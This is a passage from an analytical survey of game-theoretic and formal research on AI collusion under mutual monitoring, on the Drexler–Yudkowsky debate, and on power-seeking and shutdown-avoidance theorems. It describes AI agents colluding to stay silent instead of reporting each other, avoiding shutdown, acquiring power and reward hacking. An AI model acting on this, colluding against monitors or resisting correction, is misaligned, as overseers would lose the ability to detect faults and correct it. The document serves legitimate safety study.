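| | CliqueBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
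| **CooperateBot** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **DefectBot** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two CliqueBots get 3 each. CliqueBot defects against any other program, whether or not it is in the table, so a player who submits one gets 1 if it defects and 0 if it cooperates. Neither player can gain by switching, so a pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium. Unlike in the original game, a player who switches to defecting also makes the other player's program defect.

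Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because no program can get more than 1 against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every equilibrium of the original game in which players don't randomise remains an equilibrium when they submit programs. Like repeated play, readable code makes cooperation possible, but it isn't enough to predict which equilibrium the players will reach.

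Conitzer and Oesterheld think CliqueBot has limited practical relevance because it is fragile. One extra space in either program makes both defect, and two funds with different causes would probably have different code. The objection is weaker when many agents run the same software, and Conitzer and Oesterheld note that different people may well use copies of a single agent.

### Programs that predict each other

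A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. The obvious method is to run the other program and copy its action, but if both programs start by running each other, neither finishes.

Oesterheld proposed a simple remedy in 2019. His program cooperates outright with a probability of 1 per cent, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. When two copies meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. Every program in the chain copies that action, so both players cooperate. DefectBot would average only 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 against this program.

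In 2022, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell described DupocBot, a program that uses logic instead of simulation. Its name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs of up to k symbols for one that shows its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The proof system has to be sound, meaning that it proves only true statements.

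DupocBot defects against DefectBot, because the statement that DefectBot will cooperate is false and so has no proof. It cooperates with CooperateBot if k is large enough to include the proof that CooperateBot will cooperate. No opponent can get 5 against DupocBot, because DupocBot cooperates only with programs that are certain to cooperate back.

When DupocBot meets itself, both copies cooperate. This result is harder to see, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require an endless chain of proofs about each other's proofs. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. According to the theorem, if a proof system can prove that a statement P is true if P is provable, then the system can prove P itself.

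Let P be "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot".

1. If P has a proof of at most k symbols, DupocBot's search finds it and DupocBot cooperates. So if P is provable within k symbols, P is true.
2. This follows from DupocBot's code, so the proof system can prove it too.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P. Critch had shown in 2019 that a version of the theorem holds for proofs of limited length, so the proof of P fits within k symbols once k is large enough.
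4. Both copies find the proof and cooperate.

Löb's theorem avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Ignoring limits on proof length, let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, and the two together give a proof of P. By step 2, P is true. This shows that if L is provable, then P, which is L itself. So the system can prove L, confirm that L is provable, and conclude P. The argument takes a fixed number of steps. With limits on proof length, the proof gets longer as k grows, but much more slowly than k, so it fits once k is large enough.

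CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more trusting than DupocBot. The proof is the same four steps with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout.

Duclaux and colleagues use this symmetry to settle what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, a question Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping the two actions turns each program into the other, so they must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, while CupodBot cooperates and gets the worst payoff.

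DupocBot takes only a few lines to write, but nobody can run it in practice because its search, though finite, is far too long to complete. The argument shows that a large enough k exists but doesn't calculate it. CliqueBot and Oesterheld's program are better evidence about agents that someone could build.

### When cooperation means silence

Donors would be glad if the two funds cooperated. But suppose a principal has two agents check each other's work and report any misconduct. An agent that reports a silent partner gets 5, and the partner gets 0. Each gets 1 if both report and 3 if neither does. Mutual cooperation is now collusion, because neither agent reports the other and the principal learns nothing.

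Duclaux and colleagues have such arrangements in mind, including debate, a training method in which AI systems challenge each other's arguments. The Hugging Face incident, in which some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, also motivated them.

Two CliqueBots or two DupocBots would stay silent even with no messages between them and no later round in which to punish a report. If we count the principal as the victim, their silence is strongly collusive relative to mutual reporting, since mutual silence and mutual reporting are both equilibria of the game in which players submit programs.

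The principal can't break this collusion by paying more for a report on a silent partner. In a repeated game, raising that payoff from 5 to 10 would make collusion harder to sustain, because the discount factor needed for cooperation would rise from 0.5 to (10 − 3)/(10 − 1), or about 0.78. Against CliqueBot or DupocBot, the size of the payoff doesn't matter, because neither stays silent when the other agent reports. The principal would have to make mutual reporting worth more than 3 to each agent.

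In the model, however, the players who choose the programs are the ones who gain from cooperation. A principal who wants reports would submit two programs that always report. The result matters for AI agents only if something other than the principal's wishes, such as a side effect of training, makes them behave like CliqueBot or DupocBot. Conitzer and Oesterheld raise the related problem that program equilibrium assumes rational designers and does not explain how an agent would itself learn or reason its way to such behaviour.

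### Beliefs in place of code

Agents rarely see each other's full code. They may be able to send each other test questions, or know only that they come from the same company or model family. Duclaux and colleagues therefore replace the code with a belief, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. The belief depends on which program the opponent really is, and a designer can influence it by controlling what agents can find out about each other.

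Each program chooses its action based on its belief, using a threshold rule. It works out what it would do against each possible opponent, adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a set level, called its caution. Suppose the new version of DupocBot has a caution of 0.8 and believes that its opponent is another DupocBot with probability 0.85 and DefectBot with probability 0.15. The total is 0.85, so it cooperates. If the opponent is DefectBot, DupocBot gets the worst payoff, which could not happen if it could read its opponent's full code.

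At one extreme, every opponent produces the same belief, so the programs learn nothing about each other. Choosing a program then amounts to choosing an action, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. At the other extreme, the belief always identifies the opponent with certainty, and the game is the same as Tennenholtz's.

Between these extremes, information about the opponent helps only if it reveals something about how the opponent will act. Suppose each player can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player prefers. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the game then has exactly the same pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes as the original. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. For example, knowing which company built an agent doesn't support cooperation if the company's agents include both cooperators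 and defectors. Testing has a similar weakness, since an agent may behave well on every test input and defect on others.

### From no transparency to full

Duclaux and colleagues studied eight programs to find out how much information agents need to cooperate. The programs were CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four others that decide by simulating how the opponent would play against simpler programs. TitForTatBot, for instance, does whatever its opponent would do against CooperateBot. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

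When the programs could read each other's full code, the equilibria fell into three groups. Both players always cooperated in one group and always defected in another. The third was a single equilibrium in which the players chose programs at random and both cooperated about 61 per cent of the time. DupocBot was the only program that both players used in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

The researchers then used replicator dynamics, a simple model of selection, to see which equilibrium a population of programs would reach. Programs meet at random, and a program's share of the population grows when the program earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. All 1,000 simulated populations, each starting from a random mixture, ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every run, and in 955 of them it survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

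Adding two "troll" programs, each of which cooperates with every program except one particular opponent, lowered the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5 per cent. One troll defects against DupocBot but cooperates even with DefectBot, which gives defectors an advantage while DupocBot is rare.

In the experiments with beliefs, the researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. If eight programs are equally likely at first, a transparency of 0.5 leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely programs. Programs similar to the real opponent, in either behaviour or code, received more probability. The table shows the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium existed.

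| Caution | Beliefs based on similar behaviour | Beliefs based on similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every simulated population at or above these levels reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. No population below them did. With a caution of 0.8 and beliefs based on behaviour, all populations defected at a transparency of 0.47 and all cooperated at 0.48. Populations below the threshold ended in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges of low transparency, where they cycled without settling and both players cooperated about 20 per cent of the time.

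So more transparency sustained more cooperation, but this finding comes from calculations and simulations with a few selected programs, not from a general theorem. The researchers used Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, only to check what the programs do when they play each other. Lean confirmed the results about DupocBot and CupodBot, and 69 of the 78 pairings among a larger set of twelve programs. AI agents wrote most of the Lean code, but this does not make the proofs less reliable, since Lean checks them regardless of who wrote them.

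Such proofs are easy to get wrong by hand. Critch and colleagues stated that another of their programs would cooperate with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues show, again using Löb's theorem, that this program defects against every opponent if its proof limit is large enough.

The other nine pairings depend on an open question in logic. Sometimes a program can predict its opponent only by proving that the opponent's search for a proof will fail. Nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the same limit of k symbols. The main experiments assume that it doesn't, which affects two of the pairings among the eight programs.

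Under the opposite assumption, about 96 per cent of populations still reached full cooperation when agents could see each other's full code, but with partial information there was no longer a single threshold. At higher levels of caution, fully cooperative equilibria appeared at some low levels of transparency, disappeared as transparency rose, and returned at high levels, so a slight increase in transparency could reduce cooperation.

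### Can designers keep AI systems from colluding?

These results bear on an older dispute about whether people could safely use powerful AI systems that they don't trust. One proposal is to have several systems suggest answers to a question and others look for faults in those answers. A common objection is that sufficiently intelligent systems would collude to pass off deceptive answers as good ones. Drexler (2019) rejects this objection in *Reframing Superintelligence* and restates his case in a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. His argument has three premises.

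1. The difficulty of colluding depends on the circumstances. It is easier for a few similar systems that communicate freely, decide repeatedly, see each other's actions and know that the others are in the same position. It is harder for many diverse systems that communicate little, make single decisions and share little knowledge, especially if one defector is enough to expose the rest.
2. Developers can create the circumstances that make collusion hard, and often have other reasons to do so. Diverse critics catch more mistakes, for example, and a fixed model that treats each question separately gives more stable results.
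3. In those circumstances, collusion would be a losing strategy even for a self-interested superintelligent system.

He concludes that collusion is not inevitable, and that several untrusted systems can be safer than one. Showing that some other arrangement would fail does not refute him, because he disputes only that collusion is inevitable. But he describes the conditions for an arrangement that would prevent collusion, and does not demonstrate that it would hold against superintelligent systems.

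Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, argued against Drexler's position in their 2022 discussion. His argument can also be set out in three premises.

1. The systems all do better if they cooperate with one another than if they all defect. This fails only in unusual cases, such as when their goals are exact opposites.
2. Systems much more intelligent than people can model one another well enough to cooperate on the condition that the others will too.
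3. People can't model the systems that well. They therefore can't join such an agreement or foresee every strategy that the systems might find.

Yudkowsky therefore thinks people shouldn't rely on incentives designed to make such systems betray one another. He accepts that some possible group of superintelligent systems would fail to cooperate, but he doubts that current training methods would produce one. He also thinks developers might be able to keep weaker systems from cooperating, but asks whether those systems could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones.

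The chance of successful collusion depends heavily on whether the systems decide independently. Suppose a deception succeeds only if every critic stays silent, and each does so with a probability of 90 per cent. If the critics decide independently, 20 of them all stay silent about 12 per cent of the time, and 50 of them about 0.5 per cent. If they all reach the same decision by the same reasoning, the probability stays at 90 per cent for any number of critics. Drexler relies on diversity among the systems to prevent such correlated decisions, while Yudkowsky expects intelligent systems to coordinate despite their differences.

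Similar agents may be able to cooperate without reading each other's code. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe an agent that faces a near-copy of itself and reasons that its partner will probably make the same choice, so it should cooperate. Evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what one would expect given that one took it, supports this reasoning. Causal decision theory doesn't, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite work in which a form of Q-learning behaved more in line with the causal theory, and other learning methods more in line with the evidential one. Whether similar agents would cooperate for this reason therefore depends partly on how developers train them.

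In these models, when agents can read each other's code, neither removing repetition nor making their code different is enough on its own to prevent collusion. CliqueBot and DupocBot cooperate even in a single decision. Differences in code stop CliqueBot from cooperating, but DupocBot also cooperates with programs written differently from itself. The models don't show whether different goals or large numbers of agents would help prevent collusion, since all players have the same payoffs and only two programs meet at a time.

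The results on partial information fit Drexler's view that limiting shared knowledge makes collusion harder. If agents can't learn anything about how their partners will act, being able to read code adds no new equilibria to a single round of the game.

These models partly test Yudkowsky's premise that systems can cooperate conditionally, but they can't test his premise that the systems gain by cooperating, because it is built into the Prisoner's Dilemma. He suggested that a system might simulate a range of possible opponents and cooperate if their expected cooperation exceeded a threshold. The programs in Duclaux and colleagues' experiments follow a very similar rule, which sustained cooperation when the programs' beliefs were accurate enough.

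But the researchers set the level of transparency, and the programs could not raise it. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that highly capable systems would work out what others like them would do, even if developers tried to withhold that information. Much of the dispute depends on this assumption, which the models don't address. If he is right, and if real systems have thresholds as sharp as those in the simulations, agents could go from reporting each other to covering for each other after learning only slightly more about each other, and their earlier behaviour would give developers little warning.

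## One agent with a harmless goal: when acquiring power pays

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that some instrumental goals, meaning goals pursued because they help achieve others, are useful for almost any final goal. Many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them, whatever else they want. This thesis is known as instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the usual examples: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, and acquiring resources, information and better reasoning. Omohundro and Bostrom say little about power explicitly, but Tarsney points out that most of these goals are ways of having or gaining it.

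A robot whose only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee does better if it can prevent people from switching it off on the way. This simple model contradicts Zador and LeCun's claim that an agent with no built-in wish for power will not seek it. The formal work described below aims to show that the same holds for most goals, which is harder.

### A fork with four outcomes

Suppose an agent comes to a fork. Going left leads to outcome L, and going right leads to a further choice between outcomes A, B and C. We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw a value for each outcome independently from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, each outcome is equally likely to be the best of the four. Going right is optimal whenever the best outcome is A, B or C, which happens with probability 3/4. In those cases the agent goes right to reach its best outcome, not because it values having a choice.

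The figure of 3/4 depends on which outcomes we assume the agent might value differently, even if the fork itself stays the same. If A, B and C are three corners of the same room and the agent values them equally, we draw only two values, and the probability that right is optimal falls to 1/2. If we instead keep A, B and C separate and divide L into nine outcomes that the agent might value differently, the probability is 3/12, or 1/4.

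### Power as average success

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed the idea behind the fork into a set of theorems about Markov decision processes, the framework introduced earlier for the pricing programs. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent in a given state could do on average if it might have any of many reward functions:

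power of state s = (1 − δ)/δ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V*(s) is the highest discounted sum of rewards the agent can get starting from s, and δ is the discount factor. The average is over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the discounted sum into something like an average reward per round.

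Suppose that each reward in the fork is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and that the agent stays forever in whichever of L, A, B and C it reaches. An agent in L gets the same reward every round, so the power of L is the average of one random draw, or 1/2. An agent that has just gone right moves on to whichever of A, B and C has the highest reward, so the power of its position is the average of the highest of three draws, or 3/4. Going right is therefore more power-seeking than going left.

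This measure assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. It therefore implies, oddly, that you have the power to win the lottery, because some policy has you buy the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues also define a version that uses the best policy the agent knows about. By that measure, an agent gains power by learning more about its environment, even if the environment stays the same.

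This definition of power doesn't guarantee that optimal agents seek it. In one of the researchers' examples, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4, from which the agent can reach three final states. The other move leads to a state with a power of 2/3, from which the agent can reach two of those three more directly. With probability 2/3, the best final state is one of those two, and the second move is then optimal because the first would be a detour.

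### What "most" means

The measure of power also depends on the chosen distribution. If the only goal we consider is being in L, then L is the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues deal with this by comparing each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to the states in a different order.

We can assign the rewards 10, 3, 2 and 1 to L, A, B and C in 24 ways. Going left is best in the six where L receives the 10, and going right is best in the other 18. The researchers call an action optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with another action, if at least as many permutations strictly favour it as strictly favour the alternative, whatever rewards we start with.

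The proof pairs up assignments of rewards, so it doesn't require counting all the permutations. Suppose some assignment makes left strictly better than right. Swapping the rewards of L and A then makes right strictly better. Every assignment that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many assignments favour right as favour left. The argument works whenever the options on the right include a copy of the options on the left, meaning a set that matches them once some states are renamed.

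"Most" is therefore weaker than it sounds, because it allows ties and counts every permutation equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions may be more likely than others in practice. A developer who wants an agent to go left needs only one of the six assignments that favour it. The count would measure how often trained agents seek power only if training picked reward functions roughly evenly.

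The best-known application is to shutdown, which such models often represent as a state the agent can never leave. Suppose an agent cares about its long-run average reward and can settle in any of 100 states, each with a different value to it. If one of those states is being switched off, it is the best outcome in only one of every 100 ways of assigning those values to the states. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conclude that agents of this kind tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, including those unrelated to the game's usual score.

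They also conjecture, without proof, that optimal agents with a discount factor close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They caution that their theorems don't prove superintelligent systems will seek power, because real agents rarely act optimally and usually see only part of their environment. Later work that extends the results to trained agents relies on further assumptions about what training produces.

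### Taking resources from what matters less

An older model, from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), is about resources. Thorstad (2024) describes it in detail in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. In the model, the universe consists of separate regions. An agent adds up the value of what happens in each, and it can move resources between regions.

If the agent doesn't care about a region and can use its resources to gain value elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from it. An agent that does care about the region may still take its resources. Suppose the agent could lose at most 10 units of value from anything that happens there. If taking the region's resources would gain it 12 units elsewhere, the agent takes them.

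Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can permanently scramble a bit in one region to gain a unit of energy, then use that energy to switch on a bit in another. If a bit that is on counts for 1 in the first region and 3 in the second, each transfer raises the total by 2 per round, so the agent scrambles the first region to improve the second.

Thorstad replies that the model takes the weights as given, but the designers presumably choose them. If the designers give the highest weight to the region where people live, the same theorems imply that resources will flow towards people. This seems right, but it means that safety depends on the weights being correct, since a region can lose everything even if its weight is positive.

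### An agent that accepts an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that can gain by leaving power with its principal. A robot's only objective is to maximise a human's utility, but it doesn't know the value of an action it is considering. It can take the action without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

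Suppose the action is worth +3 or −2 to the human with equal probability, and shutdown is worth 0.

1. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5 on average.
2. A reliable human allows the action when it is worth 3 and switches the robot off when it is worth −2. Deferring is therefore worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5.
3. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 0.5 × (1 − e) × 3 + 0.5 × e × (−2) = 1.5 − 2.5e.

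Deferring is better than acting at once if 1.5 − 2.5e is greater than 0.5, which means e must be below 40 per cent. The robot defers because the human knows something about the action that the robot doesn't, so it doesn't need a rule telling it to obey.

The incentive gets weaker as the robot becomes more confident, as the table shows.

| Probability that the action is worth +3 | Acting at once | Deferring to a reliable human | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
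|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.50 | 40% |
| 70% | 1.50 | 2.10 | 22% |
| 90% | 2.50 | 2.70 | 7% |
| 99% | 2.95 | 2.97 | 0.7% |

A robot that is certain the action is good expects to gain nothing from asking the human, and any chance of human error gives it a reason not to ask. A robot that is confident but mistaken has the same incentive, so the robot has to be uncertain about the right things. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) criticise the original analysis for treating the human as an irrational player and for calculating the robot's best action only under unrealistic assumptions about its beliefs and the human's errors. The example above avoids those assumptions, but its fixed error rate is just as artificial, because people probably make fewer mistakes when an action is obviously disastrous.

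The game is a counterexample to the claim that every goal-directed agent will resist shutdown. It doesn't contradict the theorems of Turner and colleagues, because their agents act optimally for a reward function that is already settled. Such an agent learns nothing about its goal when a human switches it off, and neither does an agent that aims only to maximize profit. A harmless goal is therefore not enough to make an agent accept an off switch. In this model, the agent must also aim at what its principal wants, be unsure what that is, and expect the principal to know better.

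### From useful to pursued

Most adults would find a million dollars useful, but few would rob a bank to get it, even if they were sure to get away with it. Thorstad uses a similar example to separate three claims that arguments about power-seeking AI often run together:

- Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control.

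An agent usually has several goals, and gaining power may conflict with some of them. The argument for catastrophe depends on the claim about permanent loss of control. Thorstad raises five challenges to theorems used to support that claim.

One challenge, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorems by Turner and colleagues show that optimal agents tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown, not that they tend to disempower humanity. This is correct, and it is a good reason not to cite the theorems as proof of catastrophe. But even a little power-seeking is enough to disprove the claim that agents won't seek power unless they want it, and an agent that avoids shutdown is already a problem for a principal who wants to correct it.

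Thorstad also thinks the models describe a wise fool, an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but whose mind is represented by simple forms of reinforcement learning, which capture only a small part of human thinking. One can reply that the arguments don't depend on the agent being simple-minded. Tarsney's theorems, for example, allow any preferences over final outcomes and assume only that the agent maximises expected utility. A sophisticated agent might still have preferences that rule out taking power, but that objection concerns its motives rather than its intelligence.

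Another challenge, designer neutrality, is that developers choose rewards with care, so the behaviour of an agent with an arbitrary reward function is little evidence about the agents they will build. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad answers that they need to argue for this difficulty. That seems right, since counting permutations can show that careless design is risky but not that careful design will fail.

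His challenge about threat durability is that some of the threats seem easy to remove. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does pointless things such as counting sheep. The agent can enter Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the reasoning of Turner and colleagues, most reward functions favour going there. Either we can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or sophisticated agents will see that its states are all much the same and treat them like one shutdown state. If they do, we should also doubt the original argument, which relied on counting states.

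A defender could say that an agent that wants to earn money has no use for counting sheep, however many kinds of sheep there are. This explains why Dreamland wouldn't work, but it relies on knowing the agent's goal. The argument that the coffee robot or the profit-maximising seller would avoid shutdown doesn't depend on counting options. Thorstad's dilemma therefore weakens predictions about agents whose goals we don't know, but it does much less damage when we can say what the agent wants and why shutdown would prevent it.

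The remaining challenge is Thorstad's argument that we can't simply assume that advanced agents will lack moral understanding or motivation. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, insult her or murder her. Most permutations of a decent person's values would favour harming her, yet nobody concludes that decent people are likely to do so. Moral understanding is easier to grant than moral motivation, because an agent may know that an action is wrong and still not care. What it cares about depends on its training.

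### Could the agent easily have had other values?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) keeps the challenges about premise shifting and threat durability and adds one about permutations. An agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. An agent that values being shut down at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down, even though most permutations of its values would have made it stay on.

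The permutations would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, for instance after slightly different training. Thorstad doubts this for agents that can learn values and have had reasonable, if imperfect, training. A person raised by different parents might have turned out somewhat less kind, but probably wouldn't have had exactly the opposite values. We might add that training errors need not resemble permutations at all. A small error that makes an agent care slightly too little about stopping when told would be enough to cause trouble, and we can't use a theorem about permutations to work out how likely such an error is.

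The same paper examines an informal argument that doesn't depend on permutations. According to this argument, some advanced agents will have goals that lead them to take power from people if two kinds of error are common and hard to detect. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. One simulated agent, rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Second, an agent may learn the wrong goal from the right rewards. One that had learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests.

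Thorstad accepts that errors of this kind will occur but argues that a catastrophe requires much larger ones. The agent would have to care far too little about humanity losing control, or care so much about something else that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that loss. He thinks systems that have learned from vast amounts of text are less prone to crude mistakes. He illustrates this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. He told it to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

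That answer is some evidence that the model understood the moral problem, but weak evidence of what it would do as an agent, because describing the right choice is easier than making it when another choice would finish the task sooner. The error needed to cause harm is also smaller when more power is available, so a slight lack of concern that is harmless in an agent that can do little damage could be dangerous in one that could succeed in gaining power.

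### Biases in place of guarantees

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what instrumental rationality alone would lead an agent to do if its desires were selected at random. He finds that such an agent is more likely, though not certain, to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and, as Thorstad reports, keep its options open. These biases don't amount to a desire to dominate.

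Gallow also doubts that disempowering people would keep an agent's options open, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. This is a good objection to the idea that agents would wipe people out to preserve options. It is less convincing for other forms of control, because an agent that could overrule people could usually also leave them alone. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes one of the biases, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

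Whether a bias is reassuring depends on what is at stake. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking tendencies in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. This doesn't establish that the chance is that high, but it does mean that sceptics need to show more than that power-seeking isn't guaranteed.

### Ranking power without knowing the goal

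Tarsney asks how much of the thesis holds if we assume very little about the agent and its situation. His agent moves through a decision tree, choosing the branch at some points and following a random one at others, until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy gives a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. Roughly, a position gives the agent more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries.

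The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random from a distribution. The distribution favours no outcome in advance, rules out no range of utility functions, and makes it almost certain that the agent cares about something. Tarsney's results have to hold for every distribution that meets these three conditions. Unlike the calculation of 3/4 for the fork, they don't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent.

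He compares four ways in which position X can give more power than position Y.

| X gives more power than Y if | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too | It is more likely to choose X |
| All of Y's lotteries lie inside X's range, with room to adjust the probabilities in every direction | It almost certainly chooses X |
| X's range includes a copy of Y's with the outcomes relabelled, and other lotteries too | It is at least as likely to choose X |
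| X's range includes such a copy, with room to adjust the probabilities in every direction | It is more likely to choose X |

A small example illustrates the first row. Option Y gives the agent outcome A, and option X lets it choose between A and B. If the agent prefers B, it chooses X. If it prefers A, it can get A either way, so it picks X or Y with equal probability. If the agent is equally likely to prefer A or B, and is never indifferent between them, it chooses X with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

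The second row requires more of X. Suppose Y gives an equal chance of each of three outcomes, while X lets the agent shift up to five percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Whatever the agent prefers, it can use X to make a better outcome slightly more likely. It will therefore choose X, and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

The third row is weaker because relabelling outcomes can hide a difference that affects the agent's choice. In Tarsney's example, going up gives a 1/2 chance of outcome 1 and a 1/3 chance of outcome 2. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries. One gives a 1/3 chance of outcome 1 and a 1/2 chance of outcome 2, and the other gives chances of 1/6 and 2/3. Outcome 3 has a 1/6 chance in every case. If we swap the names of outcomes 1 and 2 in the lotteries from going down, they include the lottery from going up and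 one more. But every agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and every agent with the opposite preference goes down, so the extra option makes neither direction more likely.

These results support several of the goals Omohundro and Bostrom proposed. A destroyed agent can't affect anything, and a surviving agent can usually get the same result by doing nothing, so survival usually offers at least as many lotteries as destruction. Free information can't reduce an agent's options, because the agent can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power come close to the second row if they help with nearly every goal.

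Gallow objects that on some definitions, it is trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney agrees that his simplest results are elementary, but argues that they are still informative because they show that agents may make sacrifices or take risks to gain power, and they cover more specific goals such as survival. The results also avoid part of the Dreamland problem, because an agent that keeps every option it had and gains another can't be worse off, no matter how finely we divide the outcomes.

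Real choices, however, seldom look like this. Taking one job usually means giving up another, and seizing control may rule out a quiet life. Two positions often offer different sets of lotteries, neither of which contains the other or a relabelled copy of it.

Tarsney proves that, under his assumptions, any measure of power that compares every pair of positions will sometimes fail to predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

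| Agent | Ruling out one outcome | Boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is happy with every outcome but one wants the power to avoid that outcome, while an agent that is happy with only one outcome wants the power to bring it about. Which position has more power therefore depends on which kind of agent we expect, and we can't infer that from our ignorance about its goals. The measure used by Turner and colleagues gives each state a number only after we choose a distribution over reward functions.

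### When almost anything is within reach

The problem of comparing positions largely disappears when one of them gives the agent almost unlimited power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility, whether easy or hard to please, would never prefer another position, because absolute power includes every option the other position offers. Nobody is likely to have such power, but an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would do nearly as well.

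The attraction of power also has to outweigh what the agent could lose by trying to seize it. Suppose an agent values the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. It can attempt to seize near-absolute power, which brings the best outcome if it succeeds and the worst if it fails. If the agent expects 0.95 from doing its job, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 95 per cent. If it expects 0.10, a chance just over 10 per cent is enough.

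Some harmless goals are therefore safer than others. An agent that has to deliver one cup of coffee can almost fully achieve its goal with the power it already has. An agent that has to earn as much profit as possible may always be far from the best outcome it can imagine, because profit has no such limit. Even the coffee-delivering agent isn't entirely safe, because it would take more power to make delivery slightly more certain if it could do so without giving anything up or running any risk.

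Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may predict little in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people face strong opposition and run great risks. He also leaves open how likely real agents are to have anything like random goals. An agent might, for example, be strongly averse to taking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is just as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, but developers presumably know something about what they have trained.

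Power in his sense doesn't have to be taken from anyone else. Suppose a group of friends is ordering a pizza, and they would all accept any topping that one of them suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the order. But if they want different toppings and won't give way, one of them can be sure of getting a favourite only if the others can't prevent it.

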